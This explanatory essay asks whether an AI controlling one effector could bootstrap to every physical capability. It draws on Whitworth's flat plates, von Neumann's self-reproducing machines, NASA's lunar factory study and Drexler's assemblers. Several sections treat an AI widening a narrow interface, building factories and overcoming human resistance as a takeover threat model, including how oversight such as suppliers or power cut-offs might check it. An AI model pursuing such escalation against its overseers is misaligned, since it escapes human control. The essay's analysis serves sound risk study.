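# Could a general intelligence with any physical effector acquire every other physical capability?

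## What the argument says

The bootstrapping argument is that an intelligent agent that can do very little in the physical world at first could eventually gain every other physical capability. A commenter on an internet forum made this argument about artificial intelligence around 2014, during a dispute over what counts as general intelligence. The commenter wrote that "nearly any physical effector could be used to bootstrap your way" to everything else, provided the agent plans well and has enough time. If this is true, an AI that controls only a single robot arm, or only a budget for hiring people, could work its way up to mines, chip factories and eventually spacecraft.

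An effector is any means by which an agent changes the physical world, such as a hand, a welding robot, or a person paid to follow instructions. The forum question *How Do You Quantify [Physics Interfacing] Real World Capabilities?* divides an AI's routes to the world into people, human infrastructure, and bare physics. It proposes money as the measure of what an AI can do through infrastructure, then looks for an equivalent in physics, something that could be converted into any physical capability. According to the bootstrapping argument, nearly any effector would fill that role.

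A capability is a result an agent can produce when it chooses, such as a flat plate, a litre of acid or a working factory. General intelligence is the ability to do the range of cognitive work that people do. People disagree about whether the definition should also include physical work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that has general intelligence. Bootstrapping means using one capability to build a better one, then using that to build the next.

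A more recent restatement separates the part that intelligence plays from the part that effectors play. The blogger billjackson7, in *Interface-bound agents #2*, borrows a standard equation from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feeding it commands:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x is the state of the world, A describes how the world changes when left alone, u is the agent's stream of commands, and B stands for the effectors that turn commands into physical effects. A cleverer agent chooses a better u, while buying a second robot changes B. As the blogger understands it, better commands in a linear system only bring the agent more efficiently to states it could already reach, but in a nonlinear system they can make new states reachable. Bootstrapping means using u to enlarge B. The blogger's "recursive privilege escalation hypothesis" is that an agent with a narrow interface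 can generally widen it, then use the wider interface to widen it again. An AI that achieves its effect by emailing a dangerous design to a laboratory is using the narrow interface it already had, without widening it.

### Flat plates without a flat reference

A nineteenth-century workshop method shows that at least one kind of precision does not have to decline from one generation of tools to the next. Tools can pass on their faults, as when a lathe with a crooked bed turns crooked shafts. If they always did, precision could never improve, and an agent that started with a clumsy effector would stay clumsy.

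Machine builders need flat surfaces as references for measurement and as guides for moving parts. They ordinarily check a surface by holding it against a flatter one, but this doesn't explain how the first flat surface was made. In 1840, the Manchester toolmaker Joseph Whitworth described a way to make the first one at a British Association meeting in Glasgow. He probably did not invent the method. According to the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*, he was following the London engineer Henry Maudslay.

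*Joseph Whitworth*, an entry in Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, includes Whitworth's account of how he made flat surfaces. He took two iron surfaces, as flat as a planing machine could make them, coated one thinly with colouring matter and rubbed the other over it. The colour would have spread evenly over flat surfaces, but it appeared "in spots and patches", which marked the high places. He scraped these away and repeated the test until the two surfaces met all over. Two surfaces can meet all over without being flat, since a shallow dome fits a shallow bowl, so he added a third plate and worked all three until every pair matched.

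The algebra is short. Let a, b and c be the height errors of the three plates at a given point, each measured from its own ideal plane. Two plates touch everywhere only if each bump on one meets an equal hollow on the other. For the three pairs this gives

a = −b, b = −c, c = −a.

The first two equations give a = c, and the third gives c = −a. So a = −a, which means a, b and c are all zero. With two plates, only the first equation applies, and any dome with a matching bowl satisfies it.

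This textbook explanation is oversimplified, according to CircuitousRoot, a website on old machine-shop practice. Plates meet face to face, like the pages of a closing book, so the left side of one touches the right side of the other. If x measures the distance to the right of the fold line and y the distance along it, the condition for the first pair is a(x, y) = −b(−x, y), and likewise for the other two. Working through the three equations again gives only a(x, y) = −a(−x, y). That condition still rules out domes and bowls, but it allows any error in which a high place on one side of the line has an equally low place as its mirror image on the other.

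A saddle is such a shape. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, a web page that credits the demonstration to Jim Ash, shows this with three square sheets of paper. The upper left and lower right corners of each sheet are marked H for high, and the other two L for low. When any sheet is folded over onto any other, every H lands on an L, so three identical saddles pass the test in all three pairings. If one sheet of a pair is turned by 90 degrees, high corners meet high corners and the colour shows the mismatch, which is why the plates must be rotated as well as exchanged.

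A quarter turn does not expose every saddle-shaped error, although Ash believed it did and mentions a "crude proof" that no saddle with more folds would survive it. Ai and Wyant (1993), in *Absolute testing of flats by using even and odd functions*, worked out the same problem for optical flats, the glass reference surfaces that opticians compare in pairs using interference fringes. A surface with four highs and four lows spaced evenly around its rim looks identical after a quarter turn, so it passes that test, but a 45-degree turn exposes it. Eight highs and eight lows need a turn of 22.5 degrees, and so on, with each smaller turn recovering half of the error components still unknown. Griesmann (2006), in *Three-Flat Test Solutions based on Simple Mirror Symmetry*, found simpler solutions that use reflection in a single line.

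In theory the errors go to zero, but in a real laboratory they stop short of it. Ai and Wyant found that their main limit was reproducibility. If they took two flats out, put them back in the same orientation and measured again, the result changed, because the surroundings had changed during the long series of measurements and handling had altered the surfaces. The flattest of their three flats deviated by about three hundredths of a wavelength of light from its highest point to its lowest, and at that level noise hid its shape.

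The method also requires materials and tools. Holtzapffel's *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, a workshop manual of Whitworth's time, lists them for someone without a planing machine. The worker starts with three castings of hard iron, ribbed at the back so that they do not bend under their own weight. He needs a chisel, a smith's plane, coarse and fine files, a scraper, and red colouring matter with oil to find where the plates touch. At night he needs a candle behind a paper screen, because glare off the bright metal hides the small patches of colour. He also needs at least one very good metal straight-edge, which he has to make first by the same three-way comparison.

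He then fits two plates to each other, checks them against the third, and repeats this several times, changing which plate serves as the check. If he scrapes too deep at one spot, he has to lower the rest of the surface to match. Holtzapffel calls the process "very much more tedious" than making straight-edges, and adds that copying a finished standard is far less trouble than making an original.

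Hackaday's *When Nearly Flat Isn't Really Flat* (2023) rightly praises the method for needing no precision tooling, but the method still uses up time, iron and tools, and it requires a way to detect contact. It produces surfaces more precise than anything used to make them, which is the step bootstrapping requires. Whitworth soon used his flat surfaces as standards for his machine tools, and by 1851 he was exhibiting a measuring device, built on a true plane and a fine screw, with a theoretical resolution of a millionth of an inch.

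The plate-scraping example shows that a crude tool can make a finer one, but this is only one of many steps. Scraping plates does not smelt iron or feed the person doing the scraping, and an agent that had to supply all of its own needs would require a comparable method for each of them. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own needs that a self-copying system can meet.

### The claim with its quantifiers

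The claim is that for nearly every effector e, and for every physically possible capability c, there is a plan p that leads from e to c.

A plan is a chain of intermediate capabilities, each of which the agent can produce with the ones it already has. The plan comes last in the claim, so it may differ from one pair to the next, and no single plan has to work for every pair. "Nearly" excludes hopeless cases, such as a lamp in a sealed room where no one will ever see it, and "physically possible" excludes perpetual motion.

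A defender of the claim can avoid finding a separate chain from each effector to each capability by showing that nearly every effector leads to the toolkit of an industrial society, and that this toolkit leads to every other physical capability. Human history supports the first part for one effector, the hand, although it took many generations and very large numbers of hands. The second part is an extrapolation from the success of industry so far.

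A claim that some plan exists is hard to refute, because ruling out one route, such as molecular machines, leaves the others open. The 2023 post *Where do you lie on two axes of world manipulability?*, on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, describes the frustration this causes. However good the case against a particular technology, those who expect disaster need only reply that the AI will do "something you didn't think of". The author, who more or less shares their view, regards this asymmetry as a fact about the problem, since nobody can list in advance the ideas of something smarter. That may be right, but a claim about an unnamed plan gives very little guidance about what to expect, because we don't know what the plan would require or how long it would take. General limits on energy, materials or time are better objections because they apply to many routes at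 once.

### Three readings

People who argue about bootstrapping often have different claims in mind. The weakest, the in-principle claim, is that the laws of physics allow some path from the effector to the capability, with no limit on time or resources. The resource-bound claim is that such a path exists from a stated starting stock of materials, energy, tools and knowledge, and within a stated time. The contested claim adds that the AI can complete the path even though people or other AIs may notice and resist. For a given stock and deadline, the contested claim implies the other two, but neither weaker claim implies a stronger one.

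The LessWrong post distinguishes the first two readings using two axes. One is what physics permits given unlimited time, resources and intelligence. The other is how much time, data and experiment even a superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains) would need. The post suggests an internet-connected computer on Earth, with present human technology around it, as a reasonable starting point. An AI in that position can buy a surface plate instead of scraping one flat.

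A commenter illustrates the gap between the axes with Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century and, as the commenter tells it, could not build a working one because the workshops of his day could not make the parts precisely enough. Physics had no objection to the machine. The starting stock did. (Whitworth, as it happens, had helped to make parts for Babbage's calculating machine while working in another engineer's shop.)

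Another commenter asks how much trial and error a task needs, and suspects that complex systems require experiment however intelligent the experimenter is. The three plates are a small example. A brilliant mechanic might need fewer rounds than a dull one, but he still has to rub the plates together and look for the high spots, because he cannot deduce where they are.

Under the same post, a commenter and the author disagreed about whether opposition deserves a separate reading. The commenter proposed a further axis for how hard it is to take over the world. The author replied that this mostly follows from the first two axes, since a takeover is just another collection of tasks that are possible or not, and tractable or not. The commenter held that the new axis is almost entirely independent, giving as examples whether existing computer security works and whether everyone would unite to resist.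 The commenter has the better case, because the difficulty of a takeover changes when someone finds out about it, unlike the difficulty of smelting copper.

A person can accept the in-principle claim that an AI with one robot arm could end up running its own chip factory, since people built such factories starting from bare hands, and a dexterous arm can do much of what a hand does. They may even accept a resource-bound version, if the stated time is long enough, and still consistently reject the contested claim. One commenter points out that a superintelligence that builds its own factories has to act in the open for longer. It may need unusual materials, or unusual quantities of ordinary ones, and some components may need specialised factories of their own. A supplier or inspector could notice the project, and someone could cut off its electricity, even if the laws of physics allow it to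 succeed.

One commenter in the thread scoffs at the idea that anyone would notice or raise the alarm, arguing that nobody loses status until the very end. The two sides disagree about how vigilant people are, and neither offers evidence.

If the bootstrapping claim holds, keeping an AI away from machinery, a natural precaution against catastrophic risk, would delay its physical power but not prevent it. The AI would still have some effector, perhaps only text that people read and act on, and could use it to acquire the others. billjackson7's posts explore the hope behind this precaution, that a narrow interface might limit the harm an agent can do.

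How reassuring the delay is depends on which claim is true. The in-principle claim is compatible with a delay of ten thousand years, which in practice amounts to prevention. A resource-bound claim specifies the length of the delay, which could be decades or months. The contested claim concerns what people can do during the delay. Some of the slowest steps in any such plan, like digging foundations and waiting for heavy equipment, are also among the easiest for an outsider to see.

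## 1948 to 1982: Machines that build machines

Scraping three plates improves only their flatness. Bootstrapping requires a set of tools that can produce another set at least as capable as itself, and there is an old argument that no machine can do this. A lathe is more complicated than the parts it turns. A machine that builds another machine apparently has to contain both a full description of it and the means to carry out that description, so it must be more complicated than the machine it builds. If that is always true, each generation of machines is simpler than the one before.

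John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped shape the first electronic computers, answered this argument in lectures in 1948 and 1949. Arthur Burks edited the later lectures and included notes on the earlier ones in von Neumann's posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The argument seemed to von Neumann obviously true of machine tools but obviously false of living things, which reproduce and descend from much simpler ancestors. He thought that nobody yet understood organisms well enough to settle the matter, so he turned to imaginary machines whose every part he could specify.

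### The constructor and its description

In 1948 von Neumann described a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts of eight kinds. Four kinds handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts when stimulated, an organ that welds two parts together and an organ that cuts them apart. The machine catches parts that drift into it and tests each one to identify it. A girder, for example, is recognizable because it does not transmit a signal, and a muscle because it contracts. The machine's instructions are encoded in a long chain of girders, where a side piece stands for 1 and a missing side piece for 0.

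The design has four components:

- The constructor, A, takes a description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X from the loose parts. It uses up the description as it works.
- The copier, B, takes any description and turns it into two identical ones, without acting on the contents.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on and off in the right order.
- The description, φ, is the chain of girders.

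Suppose that X is a pump. C first sets B to work, which gives two copies of φ(pump). C then starts A, which builds the pump and consumes one copy. Finally C ties the pump to the remaining copy and cuts the pair loose. If the machine starts with a description of A, B and C instead of a pump, the same steps give

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

→ (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

→ (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

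The last line contains two machines and one description, which goes to the offspring. Burks points out that if B makes three copies of the description instead of two, the parent also keeps one and can start again.

The machine uses the description twice. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it link by link as data. If A had to build the offspring's description too, φ would need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on forever. B avoids this regress because it can copy a chain without a description of its contents. The scheme is also not circular, because von Neumann defined A, B and C to work for any X before he chose A + B + C as the X.

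He considered a machine that would copy other machines by inspecting them directly, but he preferred one that worked from a description. A machine's parts connect in all directions, which makes it hard to track which ones have been dealt with, whereas a description can be a chain that is followed from one end to the other.

Self-copying alone would be of limited use for bootstrapping, but von Neumann extended the design so that the description could cover A + B + C + D, where D is any other machine. D could be a lathe or a furnace. The offspring then includes D and passes it on to its own offspring. If a random error changes the part of the description that covers D, later generations inherit the altered version, whereas an error in the part that covers A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

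### What "universal" means

Von Neumann's constructor is universal only in the sense that it can build any machine that can be described in terms of the listed parts, provided the surroundings supply enough of them. It cannot make the parts, or anything that requires a part outside the list. Von Neumann acknowledged that by assuming the parts he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and that it might be "the more important half". He also set aside fuel and energy, perhaps to be handled later by adding a battery to the list. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, the design cannot maintain itself, so damage from outside would easily stop it.

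He later moved the idea to a setting he could treat rigorously, an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. A constructing arm extends across the grid and turns blank squares into working ones. Von Neumann left this version unfinished when he died in 1957. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) presented the first computer implementation, with some simplifications, almost forty years later. Even on this grid, the constructor can build only patterns that are inactive until something switches them on. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a book-length survey, quotes the engineer Barry McMullin's warning that what counts as a "universal" set of machines depends heavily on the context. It takes work to show that a proposed universal constructor can construct itself.

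The choice of parts can make self-copying as easy or as hard as anyone likes. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, illustrates this with a row of factory robots, each complete except for one fuse. A working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt, plugs it into its neighbour and has, in a sense, reproduced, although almost all of the complexity was already in the neighbour. The report suggests measuring the difficulty of a replication task by the length of the shortest program that can carry it out. By its rough estimates, von Neumann's grid machine needs about a million bits, while a lunar factory that starts from soil could need up to a million times as many.

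Von Neumann's proof supports the bootstrapping claim less than the word "universal" suggests, because it assumes that the components are already available. Given those components, one machine can build every other machine. An agent on Earth with money is in roughly that position, since it can order motors and bearings, but an agent that has to start with rock is not.

### The complexity threshold

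Von Neumann concluded that the argument about machine tools and the evidence from living things were both right, at different scales. A machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can make only machines simpler than itself. Above that minimum, it can make machines at least as complex as itself, and the process can become "explosive". By complexity he meant a machine's ability to do difficult things, however intricate it looked, though he was willing to use the number of parts as a crude measure. He guessed that the minimum was "in the millions" for machines built from one or two dozen simple kinds of part, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

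His design shows that machines above the threshold are possible in theory. The threshold is a conjecture, and its position depends on how one defines a part. John Kemeny, who wrote a popular account of the work in 1955, put the grid machine and its description at about 200,000 squares. That is fewer than a million, but a square is a different sort of unit from a girder or a muscle. Self-copying alone can be far simpler. A growing crystal copies its own structure but never makes anything better. As Pesavento notes, the computer scientist Christopher Langton showed that a pattern can reproduce without being able to construct everything else.

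A robot arm, a loudspeaker or an email account is almost certainly below any threshold of this kind on its own, so "nearly any effector" looks wrong if taken literally. A defender can reply that the effector never works alone, because the system also includes the AI's computers and stored knowledge. These already supply most of the controller and much of the description, but the system still lacks the constructor and the parts. An arm in a well-stocked machine shop can probably supply both by using the machines around it, whereas the same arm on a bare plain has only stones to work with.

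So the surroundings matter at least as much as the effector. Von Neumann thought it meaningless to call a machine good, bad, fast or slow without specifying "in what milieu it operates".

### NASA's lunar factory

In 1979 and 1980, researchers working for NASA took up the half of the problem that von Neumann had left out. At a workshop in June 1979, one group considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group calculated that a 100-tonne payload of ordinary machinery would need 6,000 years, while self-copying machinery would need less than 20. Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, promoted self-copying machines in a speech that year. The following summer, he visited a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara in California. The study's leaders had planned to avoid the subject, but Frosch insisted that someone address it, and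 four participants broke away to form a team.

One of them was Robert Freitas, who co-edited the 1982 report and later co-wrote the survey. The main accounts of the study therefore come from an enthusiast who took part in it, but they are detailed enough to check.

The factory begins as a seed, the initial stock of machines and materials for a self-expanding system. Five robots melt lunar soil with focused sunlight and lay it down as basalt slabs to pave a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots dig around the rim and carry soil to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements with hydrofluoric acid and other methods. A fabrication section casts metal and basalt into parts and finishes them with lasers, and robots assemble the parts into machines. A canopy of solar cells over the whole site supplies 1.7 megawatts. Setting up takes one year. After that, the factory makes 100 tonnes of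 its own components a year, enough for one copy of itself.

The team chose the seed's mass, 100 tonnes, and its copying time, one year, first and tested them afterwards. They chose the mass because it was very roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions, it fell among the estimates from earlier studies, and Frosch had already used the figure in public. They chose the time for similar reasons. The team then estimated the mass of each subsystem needed to produce 100 tonnes a year, and Freitas and Gilbreath give totals of between 63 and 146 tonnes. They took this as tentative support for the design, but called the numbers crude. Estimates for the fabrication section, which has to make the rest of the factory, varied widely, from 137 kilograms to 20.4 tonnes.

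If the number of factories doubles every working year, there are 512 by the tenth year, and together they produce 51,200 tonnes a year. The team also calculated a faster case, in which all the existing factories cooperate on the next one. When N factories share the work, the next takes 1/N of a year, so the time T needed to reach N factories is

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

For large N this sum is close to ln N + 0.58, so the number of factories grows about 2.7 times each year instead of doubling. By the tenth year there are 12,367 factories, producing 1.2 million tonnes a year. This is the basis of the report's statement that output could reach about a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years".

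That figure is optimistic in two ways. The ten years are working years, and the team's table allows two calendar years for each, presumably because a solar-powered factory would sit idle during the two-week lunar night. The formula also requires the last of the 12,367 factories to be built in about 43 minutes. A large industry could finish factories that often by building many at once, but each would then take longer to start contributing than the formula assumes.

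Both versions of the table assume the one-year copying time rather than deriving it from what production consumes. Economists use that kind of information to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. The team urged NASA to start building a demonstration system immediately, but Frosch left in 1981 and the agency's new leaders did not fund the system.

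### Closure

For complete closure, a self-copying factory must obtain all its materials, parts, energy and control from its surroundings without outside help. It must make every kind of part it contains, in large enough numbers and quickly enough to meet its copying time. When the designers find a part that the factory cannot make, they add a machine that can, but that machine may contain other parts the factory cannot make.

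Whether this process ever ends depends on a simple ratio. Suppose a first design contains n kinds of part, and that the machines for making each kind add, on average, r new kinds to the list. The new kinds then add more in their turn, and the total is

n + nr + nr² + … = n / (1 − r), if r is less than 1.

For example, a list of 1,000 kinds of part grows to 2,000 if r is 0.5, and to 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, in *Self-replicating systems* (1980), a NASA memorandum that contributed to the summer study, argued that the list must end because all existing machines contain a finite number of parts, many of them alike, and one machine can make many kinds of part. They were right, but a finite list could still be as long as the inventory of a whole industrial country. Freitas and Gilbreath concede that the minimum size of a self-sufficient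 machine economy "remains unknown".

Rare elements cause a similar difficulty. The team calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to obtain enough of an element for one kilogram of product:

R = O / (E × I).

Here O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so a product that is half iron needs only about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million. A product that is just 1 per cent copper would need about 750 kilograms of soil. (The two products are invented for illustration, while the soil figures are the team's.)

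A factory that used the 84 elements of American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of itself. Restricting the factory to 18 elements reduced this to 45 kilograms. In every case the team examined, though, the factory could reach 90 per cent closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms, so the remaining 10 per cent accounts for nearly all of the digging.

The closure of 90 to 96 per cent that supporters often quote for lunar factories comes from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle stress that the 1980 team aimed for 100 per cent closure in materials, parts and energy, and included a 7-tonne plant for making microchips. But the team thought it might be cheaper to aim for 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth. The likely imports were microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light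 and hard to make. Engineers call such imports vitamin parts, after the vitamin C that people must eat because their bodies cannot make it.

Chips top the list because it takes many tonnes of equipment to produce a few ounces of them, an observation Freitas and Merkle quote from the engineer George Friedman. Sending the chips is easier than sending the equipment, and far easier than building a factory that can make the equipment. Friedman also pointed out that 96 per cent closure means shipping 25 times less material for one factory than if everything had to come from Earth. The remaining 4 per cent can still determine how fast the system grows.

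An illustrative calculation makes this clear. Take a 100-tonne seed with 96 per cent closure, so that each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, which means 1,023 copies and imports of

1,023 × 4 = 4,092 tonnes.

The imports are small beside the 102,400 tonnes of factory at the end, but they have to arrive on time. If the factories double every year, they need 4 tonnes of imports in the first year, then 8, 16, 32 and 64. If rockets can deliver at most 40 tonnes a year, the limit takes effect in the fifth year, when there are 16 factories. From then on, the imports are enough for at most ten new factories a year, or 1,000 tonnes, and growth is linear instead of exponential. Getting from 16 factories to 1,024 then takes about a century instead of six years.

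In general, yearly growth cannot exceed the yearly import limit divided by the share that the factory cannot make. Raising closure to 99 per cent raises this maximum to 4,000 tonnes a year, but growth is still linear. If the imported parts also wear out after ten years, 100 factories of the original kind use all 40 tonnes of yearly imports for replacements, and growth stops.

A factory on Earth can get chips more easily, because it can sell some of what it makes to buy them. Its imports can then grow with it as long as chip makers have the capacity and are willing to sell. Vitamin parts therefore matter to the contested claim, in which other people may resist. If a factory has 96 per cent closure by mass, its suppliers can halt its growth by withholding the remaining 4 per cent.

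### Cells, nations and toy bricks

The forum commenter who made the bootstrapping argument around 2014 cited the NASA study and gave life as an example of self-replication already at work. Living cells are good evidence that self-replication works. Von Neumann proposed his design before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and biologists later found that cells work in much the same way. In Freitas and Merkle's comparison, ribosomes, which assemble proteins, are the constructor. The enzyme DNA polymerase is the copier, the molecules that switch genes on and off are the controller, and DNA is the description. A cell also uses its DNA in two ways, to make proteins and to make a copy for its offspring.

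Cells therefore prove that no law of physics forbids a machine that copies itself from simple raw materials, with complete closure. They are much weaker evidence that such a machine could make everything else. A ribosome links amino acids into proteins, and no cell smelts iron or makes a microchip. Cells also come from existing cells, so they show that a system above the threshold can keep reproducing, but they do not show that an arbitrary effector can reach the threshold. Von Neumann considered it "a miracle of the first magnitude" that organisms occur at all, and thought that only their ability to reproduce removes or mitigates the miracle.

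Industry is a closer match. Friedman argued that the factories of the United States, taken together, must be able to make more factories, since that is where the existing ones came from. Critics object that this system includes people. Freitas and Merkle answer that a manufacturing economy which produces all of its own structure copies itself, whether people or computers control it. Their reply holds for materials and parts, but people in factories also clear jams, fit hoses and carry out repairs, and an AI without human help would need machines for that work. The smallest system that has been shown to make all the goods of an industrial society is very large and includes many people doing manual work.

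Later designers tried to shrink the NASA design by simplifying its parts list. One plan that Freitas and Merkle quote would copy only heavy, repetitive equipment in space and keep importing anything light and complex. The equipment would start at less than 50 tons and, after seven doublings, could process about 100,000 tons of lunar material a year. The roboticist Gregory Chirikjian proposed a lunar factory that casts its parts, because castings can serve as moulds for further castings. Freitas and Merkle contrast this with the NASA factory, which would have had to reproduce its own lasers. They expect far better ratios of product to equipment from molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom.

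The four phases of the NASA team's development plan can serve as a scale for judging what people have built. In Phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from ready-made subassemblies, and the copy then has to do the same. In Phase B, the robot also assembles other useful products from supplied parts. In Phase C, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make every part, including the parts of the machines that make the parts. In Phase D, it receives only ores and soil. The team expected each of the last two phases to be much harder than anything before it.

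Built machines have stayed near the bottom of this scale. In the late 1950s, Lionel Penrose and Homer Jacobson made devices from simple units that joined into copies of an existing arrangement. Freitas and Gilbreath describe the surroundings these devices needed as highly specialised. According to Freitas and Merkle, researchers had built and run autonomous LEGO replicators in the laboratory by 2004. These replicators belong at about Phase A, since their bricks, motors and electronics came from factories. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, can print many of its own plastic parts, but people supply the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the copy.

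Work on Phase D remains on paper. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) roughly estimates the mass and time needed to start a self-sustaining industry on the Moon. It concludes that most of the technical advances still required are in robot automation and additive manufacturing, such as 3D printing. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) presents a design for a lunar machine that would extract its own materials from the ground, purify them by electrochemistry and print its major components. As of 2026, nobody is known to have built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials, or even from bars and sheets of metal.

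## 1981 to 2014: The argument enters the discussion of AI risk

In 1981 K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a way to shorten the long list of parts that NASA's lunar factory would have needed. Every part is made of atoms, only about ninety kinds of atom occur naturally, and for most purposes all the atoms of one kind are identical. A machine that could bond molecules together wherever its instructions specified would not need a different tool for each product. Drexler later called this machine an assembler. Writers on AI risk used it as their main example of how an AI with very weak effectors could obtain very strong ones.

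### From proteins to assemblers

The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested in 1959 that ordinary machines could build smaller machines, which could build still smaller ones. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed starting with molecules instead. Living cells already contain machines in which every atom has a definite place, and genetic engineers could already get bacteria to produce new proteins, the folded chain molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. Microchip makers started with large structures and handled atoms in bulk, so the size of atoms would eventually limit how small they could go. Starting with proteins would avoid that limit, because the atoms in a protein are already in definite places.

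The path has three stages. Engineers first learn to design proteins that fold into a chosen shape. They then combine proteins into machines modelled on those in living things, where collagen fibres act as cables, some bacteria swim with a rotary motor, and the ribosome reads a program and builds the protein it describes. Protein machines work only in mild, watery conditions, so engineers use them to build a second generation from stiffer materials, which can operate dry, in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures. The new machines hold reactive molecules in exact positions and force them to bond. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler compares the last step to the way people used hands of flesh and bone to make machines of steel.

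In 1981 chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold, which seemed to block the first stage. Drexler argued that an engineer has an easier problem than a scientist. The scientist has to explain the proteins that exist, which natural selection did not favour for being easy to explain, but the engineer can choose ones that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids, with 20 kinds available at each place, has 20¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰⁰. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folds predictably, there are still 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. He was right that design was the easier problem. In 2003 a group at the University of Washington designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, well over a decade before AI systems learned to predict natural shapes reliably.

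For the rest of the path he relied on analogy. He wrote that a critic who denies the path exists must maintain that protein design will stay infeasible indefinitely, that proteins cannot form complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build their successors. He answered these objections by pointing to what cells do and what organic chemists had already made. Nobody asks for proof that a clockmaker could make a clock out of zirconium, and he thought his steps were close enough to familiar ones to deserve similar confidence. Each step could also succeed in many ways, so a critic would need a general principle that ruled out all of them. Like other claims that some plan exists, this argument leaves the timing open. In the 1981 paper he warned against underestimating the time and effort but did not estimate them. In the 1986 book he gave a range of ten to fifty years, and forty years later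 nobody has demonstrated an assembler.

### A nearly universal effector

Drexler wrote that assemblers would let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including more assemblers. A robot arm can only rearrange the parts within its reach, but an agent with an assembler could make the parts, and would need only a description, suitable molecules and energy for each new capability. This removes much of the problem von Neumann set aside when he had to assume a stock of ready-made parts, because atoms don't have to be manufactured.

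An assembler cannot build everything that could exist, a caveat that Drexler made himself and that Freitas and Merkle record. Some molecular structures may have no stable intermediate stage, just as a half-built stone arch collapses unless something holds it up. Drexler was more careful in the 1981 paper than in the book, speculating that his machines could make most structures "of technological interest", which would be enough for bootstrapping.

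An assembler is also useless for making large things unless it copies itself. Suppose that it adds a million atoms a second, roughly the rate Drexler later proposed. Twelve grams of diamond contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so one assembler would need

6 × 10²³ / 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁷ seconds,

or about 19 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe. A trillion assemblers could finish in a week. If an assembler contains a billion atoms, it can copy itself in 1,000 seconds, and 40 doublings, enough for a trillion, take about 11 hours. The figures are illustrative, and they assume that molecules, power and instructions keep arriving as fast as the assemblers multiply. A shortage of any of them would make growth linear, as a shortage of imported parts does for the lunar factory.

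### Smalley's objections

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a cage-shaped form of carbon. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of four letters between the two men in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

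Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them. The atoms in a molecule are bonded to one another, so a machine only has to position the molecule as a whole. Smalley then accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked what it could make. He pointed out that the enzymes we know work in water, and that living things cannot make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. Without such materials, a self-copying machine could not build a radio or a laser. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, Smalley wrote, it was one "that has eluded us for centuries".

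Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a dry environment, at the right angle and away from anything else they might react with. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction, but seldom the one you want, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

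Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, stressed Smalley's concession about enzymes, and The New Atlantis (2004), an American journal on technology and society, wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. Smalley's argument about water is also weaker than it looks. Human bodies run on watery chemistry and contain no steel, yet people make steel by using one tool to make another. Drexler's second generation of machines applies the same idea at a smaller scale, and Smalley did not explain in his letters why that step must fail.

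His question about the length of the list was a good one, though, and Drexler did not provide a list. Some such reactions do work. In 2003 researchers at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back by mechanical force alone. But an assembler is close to universal only if the list of reactions is long and varied enough to make the assembler's own parts. With a short list, it would be a useful tool for making a few materials, and an agent that owned one would still need the rest of industry.

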